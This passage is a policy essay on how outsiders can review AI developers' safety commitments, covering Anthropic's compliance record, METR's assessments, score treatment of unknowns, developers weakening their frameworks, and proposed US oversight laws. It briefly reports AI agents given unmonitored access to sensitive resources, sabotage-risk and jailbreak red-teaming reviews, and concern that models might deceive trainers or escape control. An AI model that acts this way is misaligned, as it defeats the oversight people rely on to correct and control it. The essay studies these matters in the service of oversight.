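Outsiders know very little about how secure Anthropic's model weights are. Homewood and colleagues note that Anthropic holds an outside certification for ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. The certification is some evidence that Anthropic runs an orderly security program, but it doesn't show that the ASL-3 protections are still in place, and METR's October review did not test them.

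The baseline for that row has also changed. Until May 2025, the ASL-3 security standard excluded only highly sophisticated insiders under a state's control. Anthropic then amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all insiders under a state's control. "Maintain or improve" refers to the protections in place at the start, so a reviewer who used the older standard could wrongly find a breach.

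Anthropic pays outsiders a bounty for finding ways around its filters against weapons-related requests. Its roadmap goal was to build an internal method of red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) that finds at least as many serious problems as all the bounty participants together. It completed the goal nearly three months early, by comparing an automated system with bounties it had run between April 20 and September 11.

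Anthropic set the goal, built the system, ran the bounties and judged the result. The goal was for filters "focused on chemical and biological weapons", whereas Anthropic says the bounties in the comparison targeted its biological weapons filters. This may be only loose wording, but an outside reviewer would ask whether the bounties covered chemical weapons too.

A goal with a later date is simpler to classify. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) describes another item on the roadmap, a policy framework on the pace of AI development. In early December 2026 the framework was planned but not yet done, and a reviewer could say nothing more about it until mid-January.

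The row on assessment before deployment is easy to misread, because a rule that gives Anthropic 30 days to publish an analysis does not by itself stop its staff from using the model in the meantime. The report's section on reviews before internal deployment is a claim about practice, and nobody outside the company has confirmed when those reviews took place.

To judge whether Anthropic reported on Model 2 in time, a reviewer would need to know whether and when the company determined that the model was significantly riskier. It may never have done so, since it considered Model 2 a noticeable improvement on Mythos 5 but a smaller leap than the earlier Mythos Preview had been. In that case, the 30-day period for reporting never began. If Anthropic made the determination on or after July 15, its August 14 report met the deadline. If it did so between July 8 and July 14 and published nothing else,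 it was late. Before July 8, an earlier version of the policy applied.

CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) provides more recent evidence that Anthropic sometimes holds models back. It reports that the company postponed a release to strengthen its safeguards against unauthorized hacking, and that Amodei said he could extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January. Delaying a release puts a company with close competitors at a disadvantage, so it is better evidence of caution than a sentence in a policy. But this delay concerns the release of one model to customers, and does not show whether Anthropic assessed earlier models before its own staff used them.

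### Reporting of noncompliance

Anthropic's policy on reporting noncompliance gives employees several ways to report a suspected breach. The version released internally in February 2026 added more channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach. This could help a good deal, because many employees will be unsure whether a rule applies and reluctant to make an accusation. Outsiders don't know how many employees have used the policy or what happened to their reports.

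In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and reported that it had missed some of its own requirements. It had finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month limit. Some evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. In one area, it had not designed its tests to provide the safety margin the policy called for. Anthropic judged that all of these shortfalls posed minimal risk.

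This is the kind of disclosure an outside reviewer wants, and without it nobody would have known about the three days. Anthropic responded by extending the limit from three months to six, saying that rushing the work makes evaluations worse, which may well be true. But a reviewer who compared Anthropic's practice only with the new policy would have found nothing late.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, lists several more admissions from the August 2026 report. In one case, AI agents had access to sensitive resources without monitoring or restrictions. In another, Anthropic trained a model directly on misaligned behavior during a production run. These disclosures make it more believable that problems inside the company reach its managers, but they don't show whether employees used the official channels or whether the list is complete.

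### Meeting a commitment without settling the risk

The outside review row shows the difference between compliance and safety most clearly. Anthropic gets full marks because METR examined its report and published an assessment. METR concluded that the report could not confidently rule out misalignment, but the entry would have been the same whatever METR had concluded.

An earlier review shows that a correct conclusion can rest on weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) assessed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Its evidence included a survey of how its staff used Opus 4.6.

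METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and earlier METR research had found that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no". More fundamentally, METR thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research well before automating all of it.

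METR still agreed with the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. METR's own tests indicated that the model could not do research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated one. Based on Anthropic's report alone, METR would probably have disagreed. A profile would record the February report as published and reviewed, although its reviewer found the evidence inadequate.

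METR expected Anthropic to revise the report, so it published one review of the original and another of the expected revision. METR (2026) had done the same in March with Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. A reader who saw only the revised report would not know how the original had fallen short.

Giving an outside assessor more access doesn't always give the public more evidence. Anthropic shared extensive private data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what kinds of evidence were missing. Much of the assessment still requires the public to trust METR instead of Anthropic. This is an improvement because METR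 has less reason to reassure people, but readers can't check the reasoning themselves.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) suggests a deeper reason why these rows leave so much open. Companies do not make standardized claims about risk that someone else could cleanly verify, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Cotra worries that people are talking about "auditing" and "verifying" before the science can support it. On this view, a reviewer with access to all of Anthropic's files might still be unable to say how dangerous its models are. That seems right about the largest risks, but the reviewer could at least settle ordinary factual questions that the table leaves unanswered, such as when Anthropic assessed Model 2 and whether its ASL-3 protections are still working.

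### Turning rows into a score

A single figure summarizing a table like this, such as the percentage of commitments a company has met, can depend more on how the reviewer treats the unknowns than on anything the company did.

An invented company has made ten commitments. A reviewer finds that it met five, half met one and failed to meet one, but cannot tell whether it met the other three. Each met commitment earns one point and the half-met commitment earns half a point, so the company has 5.5 points.

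| Treatment of the three unknowns | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 5.5 ÷ 10 | 55% |
| Leave them out | 5.5 ÷ 7 | 79% |
| Count them as met | 8.5 ÷ 10 | 85% |

A newspaper could cite the same review to report either that the company keeps barely half its promises or that it keeps the great majority of them.

How the reviewer treats unknowns also affects what the company has reason to disclose. Suppose the company hides the evidence about the commitment it failed to meet, so the reviewer has four unknowns and no failures. If the reviewer leaves unknowns out, the score rises from 79% to 92%. If unknowns count as met, it rises from 85% to 95%. It stays at 55% only if unknowns count as failures, but that rule is unfair to a company with good reasons for secrecy.

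None of the three treatments is right for every purpose, so a reviewer should report the result as a range, from 55% to 85%. The company can narrow that range only by providing more evidence. The range still counts a late report as heavily as stolen model weights, so the reviewer should publish the individual rows with it.

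## Who sets the target

Even if a reviewer could fill in every cell of a profile like Anthropic's, with no unknowns left, the result would measure the developer only against promises it had written itself. This is the central objection to judging AI developers by their Current and Target Profiles. It goes as follows:

1. A compliance review measures the distance between a developer's practice and its stated target.
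2. The developer writes that target and can revise it.
3. Lowering a target usually costs less than improving practice.
4. A small gap is therefore weak evidence that a developer is safe.
5. Ranking developers by the size of their gaps rewards those that promise little.

Suppose a reviewer could score safety practices from 0 to 100, and independent experts considered 80 the minimum for a company that trains frontier models. Company A's practices score 60, and its published target is 90. A year later its practices still score 60, but it has rewritten its framework and lowered its target to 65. Company B has better practices and a higher target.

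| | Company A, first year | Company A, second year | Company B, second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 60 | 60 | 75 |
| Own target | 90 | 65 | 95 |
| Gap to own target | 30 | 5 | 20 |
| Distance to the outside baseline of 80 | 20 | 20 | 5 |

Company A's gap has shrunk from 30 to 5, although the company is still 20 points below the baseline. In the second year, a ranking by gap would put A ahead of B, even though B is much closer to what the experts consider safe.

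The gap is how far practice falls short of the baseline plus how far the target exceeds the baseline. For Company A, the gap was 20 + 10 in the first year and 20 − 15 in the second. Only the first number in each calculation measures the company's current safety, and a reader can't work it out from the gap alone.

SaferAI, a nonprofit that scores safety frameworks, notes that xAI's draft framework of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released that July, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks. xAI removed them from the final framework, published in August. This was not a breach, because the February document was only a draft, but a reviewer using the August version would have had no such threshold to compare Grok 4 against.

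### What it costs to lower a target

The argument's most doubtful claim is that a developer loses little by lowering a target. Anthropic lost trust when it dropped its commitment to pause. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the first of two long posts by Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi), examines how far the company had broken its promises. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that in almost every conversation, Anthropic employees had described the policy as an explicit commitment and urged the commenter to hold the company to it.

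Recruitment may give companies another reason to keep their commitments. Amodei writes that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. After a few do, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Amodei has an obvious interest in believing this, but if he is right, a company that drops a practice its recruits care about should find hiring harder. The effect would be weaker for a commitment that few recruits have heard of, such as a deadline for publishing a risk analysis.

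In California, a large developer risks a penalty of up to $1 million for breaking a commitment, but no penalty for withdrawing one if it does so openly and gives a reason. A company that expects to miss a target therefore has a legal reason to lower it first. The penalty for a breach is also tiny for companies of this size, and Gallagher compares it with OpenAI's valuation, which was $730 billion at the time.

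Developers have in fact weakened their frameworks, sometimes without explaining why. SaferAI compared successive versions from xAI and Google DeepMind and found these changes, among others:

| Developer | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, February to August 2025 | Outside testers would try to defeat its safeguards | xAI may give outside testers unredacted versions of its publications |
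| xAI, February to August 2025 | It would notify law enforcement immediately | It may notify law enforcement |
| Google DeepMind, version 2.0 to 3.0 | A threshold for AI research gave doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example | The threshold refers only to a substantial acceleration from historical rates |
| Google DeepMind, version 2.0 to 3.0 | It named three councils that could approve decisions | It refers to an appropriate governance function |

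SaferAI cautions that a company may simplify its public text while keeping or even strengthening its internal practice. Without a stated reason, outsiders can't tell whether the company changed the text because it learned something or because it gave up a commitment. Anthropic explained its change at length, which gave critics a lot to dispute. A company that replaces "would" with "may" without explanation gives them much less, so the most open companies may suffer the most damage to their reputations.

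A target can also become weaker without anyone editing it. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a threat, so it may stop applying once a competitor releases an equally dangerous model. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework lets the company consider, when deciding whether to deploy a model, how much risk the model adds to that from competitors' models. The reason for such clauses is that holding back a model does little good if an equivalent is already available. But if every developer uses them, each one's weaker safeguards can become a reason for the others to weaken theirs.

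The third step of the argument is therefore too simple. Lowering a prominent promise can have serious consequences for a developer, while lowering an obscure one has very few. Even serious consequences may not be enough to deter a developer. Gallagher reports that in July 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that companies would easily discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors would not tolerate commitments that cut into returns. Anthropic dropped its most famous promise less than two years after that prediction.

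### What a small gap does show

Reviewing a company against a target it set itself can still catch false statements. If Company A told customers that it met its target of 65 when its practices scored only 40, a compliance review would expose the false claim. Customers, regulators and employees rely on such claims, and they can't judge whether 65 is enough if they don't know whether the company has reached it.

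Adequacy reviews need this information too. SaferAI takes each framework at face value and acknowledges that it may overrate a company that writes detailed commitments but doesn't follow them. Its example is Grok 4, which xAI released without a model card even though the company's framework committed it to sharing evaluation results.

So a small gap between a company's commitments and its practice is better evidence of honesty than of safety. It is also some evidence that the company can carry out its plans, provided it had to change its practice to reach the target. If it just wrote down what it was already doing, the gap shows only that the description was accurate.

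### How thresholds put pressure on the Current Profile

Karnofsky's account of Anthropic's old policy, in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, gives a reason to doubt that the reviewer can even measure current practice correctly, as the argument has assumed so far. Karnofsky led the policy's rewrite, so he has an interest in showing that the old version was flawed, but he also saw closely how it worked.

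The next thresholds in the old policy concerned weapons of mass destruction and automated AI research. The policy gave few details about the required safeguards, but people generally took it to mean that Anthropic would have to protect its model weights from state-backed attackers. Anthropic's leaders thought models had a reasonable chance of reaching these thresholds within two years.

Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such strong security in that time without pausing AI development, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar. Finding that a model had crossed a threshold could therefore have done Anthropic enormous damage, and he thought it would have brought little public benefit because competitors would have carried on. The threat of this damage made him feel pressure to judge Anthropic's models less capable, and he felt similar pressure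 to judge its safeguards on track. GovAI lists the same incentive among Anthropic's justifications for the change.

In a profile, this pressure affects the record of what a model can do, and that record determines which safeguards the target requires. A developer with missing safeguards can close the gap by building them, by rewriting the framework, or by judging that its model is just below the threshold and doesn't need them yet. Readers could detect a rewrite from an archive of old frameworks, but not a generous judgment about a model.

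Such judgments often leave a lot of room for disagreement. In May 2025, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that its model posed a low risk of helping amateurs build weapons. More than nine months later, after work that included a well-funded randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky calls this area, where neither low nor high risk can be shown, a "grey zone". Honest people could disagree about a model in that zone, and a company may find it easy to side with those whose answer requires less of it.

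The same episode shows that a company can resist the pressure. Anthropic activated the protections without proof that it needed them. They were expensive, but the company could build them and keep selling its models. The pressure is presumably much greater when a finding would stop the business altogether.

Karnofsky's solution is to make the consequences of a finding less severe. Anthropic's Risk Reports are supposed to describe the level of risk without having to show that the company has met a standard, which he expects to make honesty easier. Anthropic's announcement in November 2026 that it had reached its threshold for automated research fits his prediction, though its models had also become much more capable by then. The drawback is that such a finding no longer obliges the company to stop.

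Another solution is to keep the consequences but have an outside judge decide whether a model has reached the threshold. METR has already disagreed with Anthropic about how close its July models were to the threshold for automated research, which suggests that the choice of judge would matter. An outside judge would still face the grey zone, but would not lose billions of dollars by giving the unwelcome answer. This solution would not address Karnofsky's objection that a pause by one company might achieve little, so it would work better if the same rule bound every developer.

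### Whether punishing gaps discourages ambition

Karnofsky also argues that critics can make targets worse by treating every retreat as dishonorable. He thought of the original policy as a first version that Anthropic would improve. He writes that if he had known people would regard it as sacred, he would have pushed for a far less ambitious design.

Karnofsky thinks targets work best when they are ambitious but achievable. He compares them to a five-kilometer race, in which a runner gets a faster time by trying for a personal record than a world record. Anthropic's goal of making its models resist jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to answer forbidden questions) was ambitious but achievable. To meet it, the company had to build filters into its products, deal with complaints from customers whose harmless requests were blocked, decide who could have exemptions, and make sure partners selling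 its models ran the same filters. These tasks fell to departments with other priorities. He believes the models would have been less resistant to jailbreaks without the policy.

The results for security were more mixed. Some staff thought the goal was to stop even sophisticated employees with authorized access from stealing the weights, while others thought it was much lower. Anthropic put a lot of work into limiting how fast data could leave its systems, which makes weights harder to steal. Karnofsky considers this a reasonable bet, but worries that the company neglected more ordinary security as a result. Protection against states seemed so far out of reach that the choice was between ambitious projects that were unlikely to succeed and small improvements.

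This is a good reason not to count unfinished aims as failures. If a newspaper ranked companies by the size of their gaps, Company B in the example could move to the top by cutting its target from 95 to 75, and the public would lose a useful statement of what B thought it ought to do.

Karnofsky's argument is less convincing for promises. He wants people to judge each revision on its merits, without presuming that a change is bad. But a promise is valuable in large part because others can rely on it when the company would prefer to do something else. If a company may withdraw a promise whenever it believes withdrawal is justified, outsiders have to trust the judgment that the promise was supposed to constrain. Karnofsky accepts that vague policies leave room for motivated reasoning, but thinks rigid ones can do more harm when the world changes. Judging which is worse in a particular case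 requires a standard that the company did not write.

### What an outside baseline shows

SaferAI has tried to supply such a standard. Its researchers scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on every criterion, giving less credit for phrases such as "we may consider" than for firm commitments. The figures in the latest version of the study, from 2026, differ slightly from those in the first.

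The median framework scored 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere scored lowest, at 8%. The researchers calculated that a company that copied the highest-scoring existing provision for each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

| Area | Median | Composite of best existing provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analyzing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
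| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

At least one company has already published each provision in the composite, which weakens the excuse that nobody knows how to write a stronger framework. Sixteen of the 65 highest scores came from companies outside the five that SaferAI considers closest to the frontier. But the composite doesn't prove that one company could carry out all the provisions together, or that each company has followed the provisions it published.

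Most companies could greatly improve their governance by adopting practices that banks and nuclear plants have used for decades, such as internal audits and risk committees. But even the composite scores only 39% for analyzing risks, perhaps because nobody has worked out how to do some of it for AI. A standard-setter could require risk committees now, but might have to fund research before requiring a reliable estimate of the chance that a model escapes control.

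These scores have limits as a baseline. The criteria are deliberately aspirational, and a company can score well for having a capability threshold even if the threshold is far too high. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, which still included the commitment to pause. The study is still useful as a baseline because a company can't raise its score by promising less.

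### Who else could write the target

The strongest case for letting developers write their own targets is that nobody else could write them better. According to Gallagher, the policy analyst Dean Ball has argued that SB 53 is stronger for not being prescriptive, because AI changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards and technologists should lead. California's experience gives his argument some support. The Legislature set one technical threshold, 10^26 operations, and within a year most of Anthropic's new models fell below it.

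Gallagher agrees that policymakers probably shouldn't write the technical standards, but says the companies subject to them shouldn't either. Others could write them, and there are ways to make self-written targets harder to weaken.

| Remedy | Who writes the target | What happens if a developer wants a lower one | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community Profile | A group such as a standards body or university | It can adopt only part of the profile, but others can see what it left out | Adoption is normally voluntary |
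| Target assigned by government | A government agency | It has to persuade the agency | The agency needs legal power and technical knowledge |
| Independent standard-setter | An expert body overseen by a regulator | It has to persuade the body, or politicians who can put pressure on it | It takes years to build and can face heavy lobbying |
| Dated versions with reasons | The developer | It can lower the target, but must explain why | The explanation may be poor |

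**Community Profiles.** NIST's Cyber AI Profile, released as a preliminary draft in December 2025, is one of two existing profiles that cover part of what frontier developers would need. It sets priorities for the CSF's outcomes in three areas: securing AI systems, using AI for cyber defense, and withstanding attacks that use AI. A reviewer could use it to set a target for protecting model weights, but it keeps the CSF's outcomes, which don't cover dangerous capabilities.

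Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley have written a profile for general-purpose AI based on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. It covers dangerous capabilities as well as security, and identifies a minimum set of high-priority steps. One is to set thresholds for unacceptable risk. The developer still makes much of the most important decision, because two companies could both take this step and choose very different thresholds.

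A good profile could gain some force without a new law. SB 53, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires a large developer's framework to address how the developer incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". If a recognized profile for frontier safety existed, a developer that ignored it would be expected to explain why. But if developers dominated the group that wrote the profile, the consensus might be close to what the least careful member already did.

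The UK government assigns cybersecurity targets to its own departments. Under GovAssure, introduced in April 2023, a department identifies its critical computer systems, and each system receives a Baseline or Enhanced profile depending on the threats it faces. The profile specifies how well the system must do on each outcome in a framework from the National Cyber Security Centre. The department assesses itself, an independent reviewer checks the assessment, and the department then gets a plan for improvement.

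The UK's National Audit Office reported in January 2025 that these reviews had covered 58 critical systems and found significant gaps, including several basic controls with low maturity across departments. A department couldn't hide those gaps by choosing an easier profile, but it could still influence the result by choosing which systems to call critical, so the problem of scope remains. The scheme also shows that setting a target from outside doesn't provide the money or staff to meet it.

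A government that wanted to set the target for AI developers would need authority over them, as the US military has over its contractors. It would also need to know what to require. Security experts broadly agree on how an organization should manage its passwords, but there is no similar agreement on how to show that a model won't deceive the people who train it.

Gallagher prefers an independent standard-setter, as in US financial reporting. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, a nonprofit with technical expertise, writes the accounting rules for public companies under SEC oversight. Auditors check a company's accounts against these rules, which the company did not write. Investors can compare two companies' profits because both calculated them the same way. A reviewer can't compare two AI developers' gaps like this, because each developer sets its own target.

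Such a body can still come under pressure from the companies it writes rules for. In the early 1990s, the board proposed that companies count employees' stock options as an expense, which would have lowered reported profits. Companies objected strongly, and in 1994 the Senate voted 88 to 9 for a nonbinding resolution opposing the proposal. The board backed down and required companies only to disclose the cost in a note. It didn't make them count the cost as an expense until 2004, after a series of accounting scandals. A standard-setter for AI would face companies that have at least as much money and can argue that stricter rules would help China.

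Accountants also had long experience of bookkeeping before the board existed. Much of the science that an equivalent board for AI would need is missing, as SaferAI's low composite score for risk analysis suggests. A new body could start with rules on governance, security and reporting, and add rules for measuring risk as researchers develop the methods.

Gallagher describes a variation from Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, in which the government defines the outcomes it wants and licenses competing private bodies to develop technical ways to achieve them. This would let the methods change quickly without new legislation. But developers would have a reason to choose the most lenient body, so the government would have to check the private bodies' work and withdraw licenses from those that were too lenient.

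The easiest remedy is to publish dated versions of the target with reasons for each change, which any developer could start doing immediately. Anthropic lists the date of each version of its policy in a changelog, and it published its reasons for version 3.0 on the day of the change. In the invented example, a changelog would show that Company A's gap shrank because its target fell by 25 points. It would not stop A from lowering the target or show whether 65 was enough, so dated versions work best alongside an outside baseline.

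### What US lawmakers and companies have proposed

Federal proposals in 2026 differ on who would judge developers' targets, but most would let developers write them. In March, the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws. Gallagher notes that the White House proposed no federal requirements for safety frameworks, independent verification or minimum standards. If Congress followed that advice, reviewers could lose the few legal duties they can use to assess developers.

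OpenAI published its own blueprint on June 2. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) describes it as a plan for Congress to write recent and pending state laws, including those of California, New York and Illinois, into federal law and then override the states. OpenAI also wants a stronger CAISI, the government's AI testing center. Copying California's approach would require developers nationwide to follow their own frameworks but leave the content of those frameworks mostly to them.

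The draft Great American AI Act, from the same month, would go further. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), large developers would publish their own frameworks and hire "independent verification organizations", which CAISI would license and oversee. These organizations would check whether developers complied with the law and whether their measures were adequate.

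On July 23, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a bill based on this idea, the FRONTIER Act, with two more members from each party (Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). An Under Secretary would license the verification organizations. The largest developers would have to retain one to assess whether their frameworks, governance, monitoring and safeguards "achieve acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" (Rep. Lori Trahan's office, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). The bill defines an assessment as a review of adequacy (Rep. Lori Trahan's office, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

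This would be a large change from California's law. Company A could still write a target of 65, but a licensed outsider would have to judge whether 65 was acceptable. Civil penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day, so a 30-day violation could cost $30 million, 30 times California's maximum.

The outcome would then depend largely on who decides what "acceptable" means. If each verification organization decides for itself, developers can choose a lenient one, because under the bill they hire their own assessors. If the government sets a common standard, it needs the technical knowledge that Ball doubts policymakers have. Licensing gives the government some control in either case, but only if it is willing to revoke licenses.

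Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October, angered safety advocates, who said it would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the draft would not require evaluators to have a license and would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic said it would revise the bill.

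The following month, Amodei proposed stricter oversight, as Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Under his plan, companies would assess a new frontier model's risks whenever they began training it or deploying it internally, and would report serious incidents. Government agencies or outside organizations they license would test the models, and evaluators inside each company would have roughly the same access as employees. The government could block a model's release, or its internal training and use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Other rules would limit how much AI could speed up its own development and how fast the whole industry advanced.

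These principles cover who would do the testing, who would license the testers and who could block a model, but not who would write the standard for an unacceptable risk. An agency, the licensed testers or a body like the one for accounting might write it. This gap makes it hard to tell how much Amodei's plan would reduce developers' control over their own targets.

Anthropic's rule on waiting after training shows why it matters who sets the target. Amodei, its chief executive, suggests that the law might require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model could help build its successors. Anthropic has set itself a wait of 14 days after training each model. It may reasonably be reluctant to wait much longer while its competitors don't, and two weeks is more than nothing. But if the Target Profile were based on Anthropic's own rule, a company that followed the rule perfectly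 would show no gap, even though its wait would be 46 days shorter than the lower figure Amodei suggests for all developers.

Amodei writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", since one company that defected could put the public at risk. Some critics apply this to him as well. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), which responds to an earlier version of his proposals, agrees that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in that position may favor rules that it can already meet and its rivals can't. This is a reason to have someone else write the rules, though not to reject the ones he suggests. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's November proposals were poorly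 received outside Anthropic.

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027 and have promised to make AI regulation a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass. He said a bipartisan majority large enough to override a veto is possible but unlikely.
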